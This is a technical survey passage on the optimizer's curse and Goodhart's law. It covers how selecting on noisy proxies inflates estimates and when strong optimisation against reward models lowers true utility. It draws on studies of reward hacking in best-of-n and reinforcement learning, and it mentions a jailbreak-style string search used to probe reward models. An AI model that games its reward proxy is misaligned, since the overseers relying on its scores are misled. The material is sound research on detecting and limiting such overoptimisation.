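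Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Call the option with the highest score the winner, and the one with the highest true utility the best. The best option's utility is at least the winner's, so

M(winner) − U(winner) ≥ M(winner) − U(best)

The winner's score is at least the best option's score, so the right-hand side is at least M(best) − U(best). This difference averages zero because each score is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The winner's overstatement therefore averages at least zero. The proof holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or are correlated across options.

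The curse is largest when the options are equally good, because the differences between their scores are then entirely due to error. In Smith and Winkler's example with three equal options and independent normal errors, the winner's score overstates its value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54.

Differences between the options reduce the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they replaced the published results after a reader noticed an error in the simulation:

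| Δ | Overstatement, as first published | Overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The first set of figures matches the difference between the winning score and the value of the best option, but the curse concerns the value of the chosen option, which is sometimes worse. At Δ = 2, the decision maker chooses correctly 92% of the time but still overestimates the result by a fifth of a standard deviation.

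The curse is also smaller when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler take two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high on average. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. Models compared on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. Only the errors that differ between models contribute to the curse, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together and gives no model an advantage.

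*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions of its instruction, and the system scores them on a small set of test questions. For normal errors, theory predicts that the winner's true lead over the round's average is a fixed share of its measured lead, s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the versions' true effects and e is the standard deviation of the errors they do not share. This share is ρ² calculated within a single round.

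To check the prediction, Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 further questions, then repeatedly split those questions into a small part for choosing the winner and a large part for measuring its true lead. They did this for nine combinations of model and task, using 8 to 256 questions to choose the winner. The predicted share differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. With only 16 questions, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The normal formula predicted too large a share where the true effects had heavy tails, which were partly due to occasional disastrous rewrites. Using the actual distribution of effects instead reduced the average difference to 0.034.

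### Correcting the estimate and correcting the choice

Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by combining each score with prior knowledge of how utility varies among the candidates, then ranking the candidates by expected utility. When utility and error are both normally distributed, this shrinks every score towards the pool's average. If the prior knowledge is right, the curse disappears. The expected utilities already take all the scores into account, and the scores determine which candidate wins, so learning that a candidate has won adds no information.

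When every candidate has the same noise ratio, the correction shrinks every score by the same factor, ρ², so it lowers the winner's estimate without changing which candidate wins. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) illustrates this limit with two models that have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. On average, the higher score overstates the winner's true rate by about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the models. It belongs to the better model only about 56% of the time. Correcting the scores reduces the inflation but doesn't make the models easier to rank. With a gap of ten points, the inflation is negligible and the better model almost always wins.

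Equal shrinkage can still change the decision if one option is to keep the current instruction. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the current one. Suppose a version lowers true accuracy by e, and its measured gain has an error with standard deviation e. It looks better about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the measured gain averages 0.53e while true accuracy falls by e. Selection never makes the average result worse than the pool average, but utility falls here, even with normal and independent error, because the whole pool is worse than the current instruction.

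Shrinking the measured gain towards the pool's average effect, μ, gives a stricter rule when μ is negative. If the versions' errors are independent, the system should adopt the winner only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For example, if versions lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation s of 4 points, and the error has a standard deviation e of 8 points, the winner needs a measured gain of more than 8 points. This rule is optimal for a single decision with fresh test questions. Over whole runs that reused the same questions, the variants of the rule that Hu and Tang tried did not reliably beat adopting anything that scored higher.

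When error sizes differ between candidates, shrinkage can also change which candidate wins. Suppose the true accuracies in a pool of models average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Model A scores 78% on a test of 100 questions, and model B scores 76% on a test of 10,000. The standard errors are about 4.6 and 0.46 points, so shrinkage leaves A with 30% of its lead over the pool's average and B with 98%. Their expected accuracies are 72.4% and 75.9%, so B is the better choice.

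Choosing by raw scores becomes more dangerous in such pools as selection pressure rises. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different averages and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average. The same can happen in a pool where half the candidates have a U of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other half have a U of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. As the threshold on M rises, the average U of the selected candidates first climbs from 0.5 to 0.63, then falls to 0.5 at a threshold of 2 and 0.06 at a threshold of 4. Although the errors are normal within each half, their size depends on U, so the guarantee for independent errors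 does not apply.

A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best. But the variance of the nine labels is about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the estimate for each box should keep only about 7% of its label's distance from the average of 48.6. The estimate for the box labeled 60 is then 49.4 coins, slightly fewer than in the exact box, and it actually held 45, as did the other eight.

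This calculation estimated the spread of true values from the scores, which is one answer to Ben-Haim's objection that the required distributions need a source. Hu and Tang did the same with their instruction rewrites. In tests with 16 questions, the winners' raw leads differed from their true leads by 5.0 percentage points on average, and shrinking the raw leads reduced the difference to 0.6. The shrinkage factor estimated from any single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

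Ben-Haim proposes a method that needs no distribution. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable utility and chooses the candidate whose score could be wrong by the most standard errors without its utility falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 74%, model A's score could be wrong by 0.9 standard errors and model B's by 4.3, so B is again the better choice. If the minimum is above about 75.8%, A is the better choice. The choice can therefore depend on how much utility the decision maker considers enough, but it doesn't require an assumption about the pool.

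## How the tail of the error decides what happens to utility

Suppose that half the candidates are bad, with U = 0, and half are good, with U = 1. The error ξ is independent of U. A bad candidate reaches the threshold t only if its error is at least t, while a good one needs an error of only t − 1. Let r be the ratio of those two chances:

r = P(ξ ≥ t − 1) / P(ξ ≥ t)

Good and bad candidates are equally common, so r good ones are selected for every bad one. The share of good candidates among those selected is r/(1 + r), which is also the average U of the selected candidates. The table gives this share for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with rate 1, and a power-law error with P(ξ ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x above 1.

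| Threshold t | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If the error is normal, its probability falls by a larger factor with each extra unit, so r grows without limit and almost every high scorer is good. If the error is exponential, its probability falls by the same factor, e, with each extra unit, so the share of high scorers who are good stays constant from t = 1 on. Under the power law, r is (t/(t − 1))³, which approaches 1. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the candidate is good.

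The correlation between the proxy and U in the base distribution does not predict this. The power-law error has the smallest standard deviation of the three, 0.87, so its proxy has the highest correlation with U, 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the other two.

### What an extreme score reveals

The same pattern holds for any U with an upper and a lower limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, look at how fast the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. Call this rate λ. If a candidate has one more unit of U, it needs one less unit of error to explain the same score, and that makes the explanation more likely by a factor of about exp(λ). Among candidates with extreme scores, each level of utility u therefore keeps its original frequency multiplied by exp(λu), and the average utility tends to

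E[U exp(λU)] / E[exp(λU)]

For a normal error, λ is infinite and the limit is the maximum attainable utility. For an exponential error, λ is finite and the limit lies between E[U] and that maximum. For power laws, lognormal errors and tails such as exp(−√x), λ is zero and the limit is E[U].

Gui and colleagues also show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and exponential errors, the expected U never falls as the score rises, so more selection never hurts. This holds for any distribution of U. If the logarithm is not concave, there is some two-valued U whose expected value falls at some point as the score rises.

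### Utility without an upper limit

When U has no maximum, the tails of both U and the error ξ matter. Kwa and colleagues prove one theorem for errors with very light tails and another for errors with heavy tails. Both theorems assume threshold selection and that U and ξ are independent.

The light-tailed result, their Theorem 6, requires that P(ξ ≥ t + 1)/P(ξ ≥ t) tend to zero, so that r grows without limit. U needs a finite mean and no upper bound. Then E[U | M > t] → ∞. To see why, pick any level c and compare the candidates with U below c to those with U above c + 1. Everyone in the better group needs at least one unit less luck than anyone in the worse group, so among the selected, the odds of worse to better are at most

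P(ξ ≥ t − c)/P(ξ ≥ t − c − 1) · P(U < c)/P(U > c + 1)

The left-hand factor goes to zero and the right-hand one is fixed. Selection also cannot lower the average utility within the group with U below c, so the overall average eventually exceeds c. Since c was arbitrary, the average grows without bound, however thin the tail of U is. This is the same argument as in the two-valued example, with "below c" and "above c + 1" in place of 0 and 1.

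The heavy-tailed result, Theorem 5, concludes that E[U | M ≥ t] → E[U]. It has three conditions besides independence:

- U has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which means that P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > x)/P(ξ > x) → 2 for two independent errors ξ₁ and ξ₂. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is.
- The tail of U is sufficiently lighter than that of the error: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(U > t)/P(ξ > t) → 0.

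The proof starts from the weight that selection gives a candidate with U = u relative to one with U = 0, which is P(ξ > t − u)/P(ξ > t). If these weights were all 1, selection would leave average utility unchanged. Kwa and colleagues choose a distance h that grows slowly with t and split the possible values of U into four regions.

1. Below −h, the weights lie between 0 and 1, and U is hardly ever so low. Because U has a finite mean, this region contributes less and less to the average as h grows.
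2. Between −h and h, which comes to hold nearly all candidates, the weights are close to 1 because the error's tail is so flat. For the 1/x³ tail with t = 10,000 and h = 100, they run from 0.97 to 1.03.
3. Between h and t − h, a candidate needs both a fairly high U and a fairly large error. For a subexponential error this is much rarer than a single enormous error, by enough to outweigh the fact that U can be nearly as large as t.
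4. Above t − h, the candidate's own utility accounts for the score. Such a candidate needs little or no luck, so its weight is huge. The third condition makes these candidates so rare that their total contribution still vanishes.

Only the second region survives in the limit, and selection barely changes the mix of candidates there.

Exponential error is not subexponential, and its tail ratio neither vanishes nor approaches 1, so neither theorem covers it. The weights are proportional to exp(λu), as in the bounded case. If U is normal, this weighting shifts its whole distribution up by a fixed amount, and average utility levels off at 1/ε standard deviations above the mean. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.90, that is 2.06 standard deviations. With normal error, average utility would pass that level before selection reached the top 1%.

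To see how large n must be before the limiting behavior appears, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They set the standard deviation of U to 2 and that of the error to 1 wherever it was finite. With normal error, U kept rising. With Student's t or lognormal error, U rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in most of them the fall began at an n of about 100 or 1000. With Lévy error, which has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite, U never got clearly above its starting value.

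Theorem 5 does not cover one of those six combinations, in which U follows a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the error is lognormal. U has the heavier tail in this case, because a power-law tail eventually decays more slowly than any lognormal tail, so U must increase in the limit of strong optimization. In the simulation, however, U declined at the optimization pressures that could be reached.

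### When U and the error both follow power laws

Utility behaves differently without the requirement that p exceed 1. Suppose that P(U ≥ x) falls as x⁻ᵇ and P(ξ ≥ x) as x⁻ᵃ, so that a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. A score above a high threshold t then comes from an extreme U or an extreme error, rarely both. If the error has the heavier tail (a < b), the share of these scores that come from an extreme U shrinks roughly as t⁻⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾. But U is at least about t in those cases, so they add roughly t¹⁻⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾ to the average utility.

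If b exceeds a by more than 1, this contribution vanishes and the average U among the selected returns to E[U]. If b exceeds a by less than 1, the contribution grows without limit as t increases. For example, when b = 3.5, a = 3 and both distributions start at 1, only about one high score in a hundred is due to U at t = 10,000. But U averages more than 10,000 in those cases, which raises the average over all the selected by more than 100. For Goodhart's law to wipe out the gains, the error's tail must therefore be heavier than U's by more than one power of t.

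El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this pair of distributions through the correlation ρ_q (their exponents describe densities and are each one higher than a and b). As printed, their theorem makes the correlation negative under strong selection whenever b − a is between 0 and 2. However, the constant in their formula changes sign at b − a = 1, so the correlation approaches zero from above when the difference is smaller than that. With this correction, the results for utility and correlation line up:

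| Tails | Average U among the selected | ρ_q |
|---|---|---|
| U heavier (b < a) | Rises in proportion to t | → 1 |
| Error heavier by less than one power | Rises without limit, but more slowly than t | → 0 from above |
| Error heavier by more than one power | Returns to E[U] | → 0 from below |

When U has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. For example, if the returns of business ventures follow a power law and forecasts of them have normal errors, the forecasts might rank ordinary ventures badly, but an enormous forecast would almost certainly indicate an enormous return.

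### Why the correlation turns negative

The sign of ρ_q depends on how far candidates overshoot the threshold. At t = 4 in the two-valued example, good candidates that get through have needed an error of at least 3 and bad ones an error of at least 4. The average excess over what they needed is:

| Error | Good candidates | Bad candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 |
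| Power law | 1.50 | 2.00 |

With normal error, high-utility candidates that pass a cutoff on M exceed it by more on average than low-utility ones, so higher scores still go with higher utility. With exponential error, the average excess is the same for both groups, and the correlation between score and utility among those that pass is exactly zero. With power-law error, the average excess is x/(a − 1), where x is the error a candidate needed to reach the cutoff and a is the tail exponent. Low-utility candidates needed more error, so they end up with higher scores on average.

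Each extra unit of U thus lowers a selected candidate's expected score by 1/(a − 1), however high the threshold is. The spread of selected scores grows in proportion to t, so this fixed slope matters less and the correlation rises back toward zero. In the two-valued example, the correlation starts at 0.50, crosses zero at t = 1.67, reaches −0.16 at t = 2 and is back to −0.03 at t = 10.

The share of good candidates is 0.82 when the correlation crosses zero, but it keeps rising to 0.89 at t = 2. The correlation turns negative before utility peaks because it also reflects candidates far above the threshold, where bad ones are more common. A developer who stopped when the correlation reached zero would stop too early.

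### Uniform utility and a rule of thumb

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the exponential and power-law cases for U uniform between 0 and 1. Their constants need correcting, because the paper takes the variance of this U as 1 when it is 1/12. With the right variance, an exponential error with noise ratio ε has the rate λ = √12/ε. Once the selected fraction falls below (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, further selection changes nothing, and U stays at

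1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ

If U and the error have equal standard deviations, λ is 3.46 and mean U levels off at about 0.74 once selection keeps fewer than 28% of the candidates. Under the printed formulas, it would level off at 0.52 once selection keeps fewer than 87%, which makes the proxy look nearly worthless.

For a power-law error with exponent 3, average utility works out at t/(2t − 1) for every threshold above 1 + ε/3, so it sinks towards one half. The next table compares three proxies that all have a correlation of 0.90 with a uniform U:

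| Selected fraction | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A team that always keeps at least the top 10% has no reason to prefer normal error to power-law error. The two differ only under stronger selection, and when only the top 0.01% is kept, the proxy with power-law error has lost more than four fifths of its gains in utility.

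For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction q smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. They conclude that one should keep at least the top 49% at a correlation of 0.90 and at least the top 14% at 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are much too cautious. The rule comes from a theorem about the threshold at which even a perfect candidate starts to need an unusually large error. Near that point, for a small ε and an exponent of about 3, the correlation among the selected can be as low as −0.5. With the variance corrected, and with a ratio that the theorem inverts put right, the selected fraction at that threshold is

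q ≈ ε √((a − 2)/(12a))

This is always below 0.29ε, and for a = 3 it is ε/6. In the last column of the table, the correlation turns negative at about the top 25%, and U peaks at 0.89 when selection keeps about the top 12%. Following the rule and keeping the top 49% would give a U of 0.74, which is lower than U at the top 1%, well past the peak.

The rule also depends on U being bounded. In the case with two power laws where the correlation turns negative at about one candidate in four million, ε is 1/256. Applying the rule would mean stopping at one candidate in 256, when selection could be about 16,000 times stricter before the correlation turned negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out this later onset.

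They could not analyse lognormal error, but their numerical calculations suggested that U might rise, fall and then rise again to a higher peak. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for a smaller ε. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues shows that U eventually returns to 0.5 either way, because lognormal error is subexponential and a uniform U has no tail.

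The number of samples it takes for U to start falling depends on the error's tail exponent, a. Gui and colleagues show that in best-of-n, the gain in U over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −1/a. At n = 512, that factor is 0.08 for a = 2.5 but 0.81 for a = 30. They simulated a uniform U with t-distributed errors at six levels of correlation. With up to six degrees of freedom, U began to fall within 512 samples at every level. With thirty, U was still rising at 512 samples, although the error is heavy-tailed by definition and U must eventually fall.

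### Which tail do reward models have?

We can't observe the error ξ without knowing U, but the scores M give some information about its tail. If U and ξ are independent and U is above −c at least half the time, then P(M ≥ t) is at least half of P(ξ ≥ t + c), so a heavy tail in ξ would also produce a heavy tail in M. Light-tailed scores therefore point to light-tailed errors. Heavy-tailed scores don't establish that the error is heavy-tailed, because the heavy tail might come from U.

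Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in this way, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also had the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored these with Starling.

The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could be a sign of a power law. The Hill estimator, which for a power law settles at 1/a further into the tail, stayed near 0.2 for the highest scores and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the chatbot's text, because nobody optimises a model that starts out producing random tokens.

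Sampling cannot reach very far into a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find strings that get past a chatbot's safeguards. The best string it found scored 2.24 with Starling. The chatbot would produce that string about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A policy that output it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chatbot and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A threshold that kept only the top one response in 600,000 would use the same 13.35 nats. The search found no sign of the rare, gigantic scores that make heavy tails dangerous, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

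### How much a tail test can establish

A sample of 16,000 gives little information about the error beyond the top one in 16,000. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of candidates, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of U. This is why a best-of-1000 search almost never returned the exploits that made up one in a million candidates. They also show that adding a rare heavy-tailed component to a light-tailed error can leave a finite sample looking the same and still eventually force U back to its mean. The tests on Starling are therefore reassuring for searches over hundreds of responses, but much less so for reinforcement learning, which can reach outputs that no sample of 16,000 would contain.

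A finite set of outputs cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but in practice the outcome depends on the tail's shape over the range that a search can reach. If the power-law error in the two-valued example is cut off at 100, only good candidates can pass a threshold above t = 100, so the share of good ones ends at 1 and the proxy is technically perfect in the limit. Yet at t = 10 the share is still 0.58, and only one candidate in 65 million scores above 100.

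A harder problem is that the tail of a score depends on its scale. If a developer replaced every score M by exp(M), normal scores would become lognormal and so heavy-tailed, but best-of-n and threshold selection would pick exactly the same candidates. The theorems apply to whichever scale makes the error independent of U, and nothing guarantees that a reward model's raw output is on that scale. (Reweighting by exp(M/β) does depend on the scale, so for that procedure the tail of the raw score matters in its own right.)

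Later work on heavy-tailed rewards does not settle the question. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists reward-model scores among the places where heavy tails arise, but it cites Kwa and colleagues, whose own tests pointed to light tails. In their experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed, for example by transforming the scores while preserving their order, and also studied token-level attacks on the reward.

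In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescaled real scores to lie between 0 and 1, then estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses per prompt. The tails ranged from light to heavy, but by "heavy" they mean that many responses score near the maximum, which is almost the opposite of a few responses scoring far above the rest. Their result does show that the top of the score distribution varies a great deal between prompts, so a test that pools all prompts may hide the ones with the worst tails.

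A better test is available when answers can be marked right or wrong. Gui and colleagues suggest looking only at the scores of incorrect answers. U is 0 for all of them, so differences in their scores are differences in error. One then plots the logarithm of the share of these answers that score above each level. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, a line that bends downward indicates a lighter tail, and a line that flattens out indicates a heavier one.

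They also measured the effect on utility directly, testing 13 reward models on public data with 32 responses per prompt and five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. The top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at best-of-32. With three others, including a Starling 7B model, every increase in n made the programs worse.

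The tail of the scores did not predict these failures. Gui and colleagues tested which measure could identify the cases where limiting n would help. The accuracy of the top responses identified them almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. The spread of the top scores had an area of 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

Heavy tails could not have explained the programming failures. If the error is independent of utility, selection never pushes utility below the pool's average. The top eighth was worse than average, so the reward model's errors must favour incorrect programs. Kwa and colleagues came to a similar view. Their tests found light tails, which should have prevented U from falling if the errors were independent, yet earlier experiments had found that U falls when developers optimise hard against small reward models. They think a stronger search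 might uncover heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier ones, but they favour the explanation that the error depends on the utility.

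## When the error depends on the true utility

If the error depends on U, light tails may not be enough to protect U. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs. U is the probability that an output is acceptable. M is 0.6 times U plus 0.4 times a spurious score for a feature that raters rewarded but that doesn't make an output acceptable.

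| Output | Base probability | U | Spurious score | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the base distribution, U averages 0.74 and has a correlation of 0.88 with M, because A scores higher than B on both and C is rare. But C has the highest M, so maximising M always produces C, which has a U of 0.4. Heavy tails don't cause this, since no error is larger than 0.28.

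Mild selection raises the average U, which is 0.84 for the winner of a best-of-4 search, because the search usually finds an A and seldom finds a C. The average falls to 0.81 at n = 10, drops below that of a random output at n = 19, and is 0.47 at n = 100.

### Pass rates

Let w(u) be the probability that a candidate with utility u passes the threshold t. Selection multiplies the frequency of each level of utility by its pass rate, so

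E[U | M ≥ t] − E[U] = Cov(U, w(U)) / E[w(U)]

Selection therefore lowers the average U exactly when the covariance between U and the pass rate w(U) is negative. If the error ξ is independent of U, then w(u) = P(ξ ≥ t − u), which never falls as u rises. If ξ depends on U, this probability must be calculated separately for each u, and candidates with lower utility may pass more often.

Gans derives a similar result for reweighting by exp(M/β). With M = U + ξ, reweighting multiplies the frequency of each utility level u by a factor proportional to

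exp(u/β) · E[exp(ξ/β) | U = u]

Under independence, the second term is the same for every u and cancels out. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(u), the second term is exp(σ(u)²/(2β²)). As β shrinks, 1/β² grows faster than 1/β, so a difference in σ(u) eventually outweighs any difference in utility.

Even a small difference in error size can make reweighting favour bad candidates. Suppose that good candidates have a U of 1 and a normal error with standard deviation 1, while bad candidates have a U of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Reweighting at β = 0.44 multiplies the odds of good to bad by 3.1. At β = 0.22 it leaves the odds unchanged, and at β = 0.1 it divides them by about 160,000. With a threshold, bad candidates pass more often than good ones only when t is above 6. At t = 6, about one candidate in 3.5 million of either kind passes, so a best-of-1000 search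 would still favour the good candidates.

### Unbiased error that is larger for mediocre candidates

Kwa and colleagues consider replacing independence with the weaker assumption that the error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every level of U. They give a counterexample showing that this is not enough. In it, U is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when U is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise.

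An excellent candidate in this pool can pass a high threshold only on merit, while a mediocre one can pass by luck. Luck is far more common, because the error has twice the standard deviation of U. At t = 4, about 580 mediocre candidates pass for every one whose U is really above 4. The table compares the average U of the selected candidates with what it would be if every candidate had an independent error with variance 4:

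| Threshold t | Error only when U is between −1 and 1 | Same error for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average U in their example as 0, but it is 1. The mediocre candidates all have the same error distribution, so among them a higher U still makes passing easier. For large t, the pass rate in this group grows with u roughly as exp(tu/4), which concentrates the selected candidates just below U = 1. Their conclusion still holds, because the average U cannot exceed 1 in the limit, whereas it would grow without bound if the error were independent of U.

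A small change to the example does give a limit of 0. Let the standard deviation of the error be σ(u) = 2 − |u| for u between −1 and 1, so that it is largest at u = 0. For large t, the pass rate at utility u is roughly exp(−(t − u)²/(2σ(u)²)), which depends far more on σ(u) than on the u in the numerator. More generally, if U is bounded and the error is normal with a standard deviation that is largest at one level of utility, strong selection drives the U of the selected candidates to that level, even if it is the lowest one.

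### Correlated normal variables

Dependence does much less damage when U and ξ are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out this case. Let U have variance 1 and ξ have variance ε², and let c be their covariance. As t grows,

E[U | M ≥ t] ≈ t · (1 + c)/(1 + ε² + 2c)

ρ_q ≈ (1 + c)√(1 + ε² + 2c) / (t√(ε² − c²))

When the error and U are jointly normal, U rises without limit while the correlation vanishes, just as under independence. This happens because the error can be written as cU plus independent noise, so M equals (1 + c)U plus that noise. The dependence only rescales the contribution of U, and the noise has the same spread at every level of utility.

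Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that U has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees the condition that matters, that 1 + c is positive. If c is below −1, U falls without limit as t rises. However, 1 + c is also the covariance between M and U in the base distribution, so such a proxy would be negatively correlated with U there, and anyone who could measure U on a random sample would reject it.

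They also conclude that a positive covariance lowers the expected U. This is true for a fixed threshold when ε is below 1. But a positive covariance also spreads out the scores, so more candidates pass the same threshold. For a fixed selected fraction, the effect is usually the opposite, as in this example with ε² = 0.5:

| Covariance c | Gain in U per point of M | Correlation ρ | Average U in the top 1% |
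|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 2.39 |

A best-of-n search fixes n and lets the threshold fall where it may, so the last column is the relevant one for most developers.

When the covariance is close to its largest possible size, ε, all candidates lie almost on a straight line. The correlation then stays close to 1 until selection is extreme, but it still falls to zero in the limit.

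The paper's abstract states more broadly that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both U and the error are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' counterexample contradicts this, since both variables are light-tailed and U still levels off. The result requires joint normality, which rules out errors that are larger for some values of U than for others.

### An error that grows as utility shrinks

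Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has exactly this kind of error. U follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. The error is at least η, and its chance of exceeding a larger value x depends on U:

P(ξ ≥ x | U = u) = exp(−u((x/η)ᵃ − 1))

Averaged over all candidates, this gives a power law, P(ξ ≥ x) = (η/x)ᵃ. Candidates with a high U almost never have a large error, so an enormous error is a sign that U is close to zero. The result is that

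E[U | M ≥ t] ≈ (η/t)ᵃ

for very large t, which goes to 0. If the same power-law error were independent of U, strong selection would return U to its starting average of 1. The dependence turns a useless proxy into the worst possible one.

None of this is obvious from the base distribution. With a = 3 and η = 0.5, the correlation between M and U is 0.90, and U behaves as follows:

| Threshold t | Selected fraction | Average U |
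|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 1.0 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,200 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 1 in 12,000 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.2 |

As selection tightens, U is still rising at the top 1%, peaks at about 6 when roughly one candidate in 700 is kept, and then collapses. Up to the peak, most high scores come from candidates with a high U. But the exponential tail of U shrinks faster than the power-law tail of the error, so beyond some point nearly all high scores come from large errors, and therefore from candidates with almost no utility.

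Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that U goes to 0 faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a larger exponent a makes (η/t)ᵃ shrink faster. This result depends on measuring pressure by the threshold t, and is surprising because lighter tails are usually safer. For very large t, the fraction q of candidates that pass is also approximately (η/t)ᵃ, so the average U of the selected candidates is roughly q, whatever the exponent.

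A lighter tail also delays the collapse until selection is stronger. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.90 and a = 3, the average U drops below 1, its value without selection, when selection keeps about one candidate in 15,000. With the same correlation and a = 6, this happens at about one in 1.3 million. A developer choosing between the two proxies should still prefer the one with the lighter tail.

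### Utility without a floor

If U has no minimum, dependent error can make the expected U fall forever. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction of such a case, −U is exponential with mean 1, so U is never positive and averages −1. Half the time, the error is a fixed negative number. The other half, it follows a power law whose tail exponent is

3 + 1/(1 + |U|)

The exponent is 4 at U = 0 and approaches 3 as U gets worse, so the error has the heaviest tails for the worst candidates. At every level of U, the fixed negative number keeps the average error at zero and the scale of the power law keeps the variance the same, so checking the mean or variance would not reveal the difference in tails.

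For a candidate with U = −h, the pass rate at a high threshold is roughly proportional to t⁻³ · exp(−ln t/(1 + h)), and the density of such candidates is exp(−h). A larger h makes the candidate rarer but gives it a heavier tail. The product of the two is largest at

h = √(ln t) − 1

The most common utility among the selected therefore falls without limit as t rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that their average utility falls at least in proportion to √(ln t).

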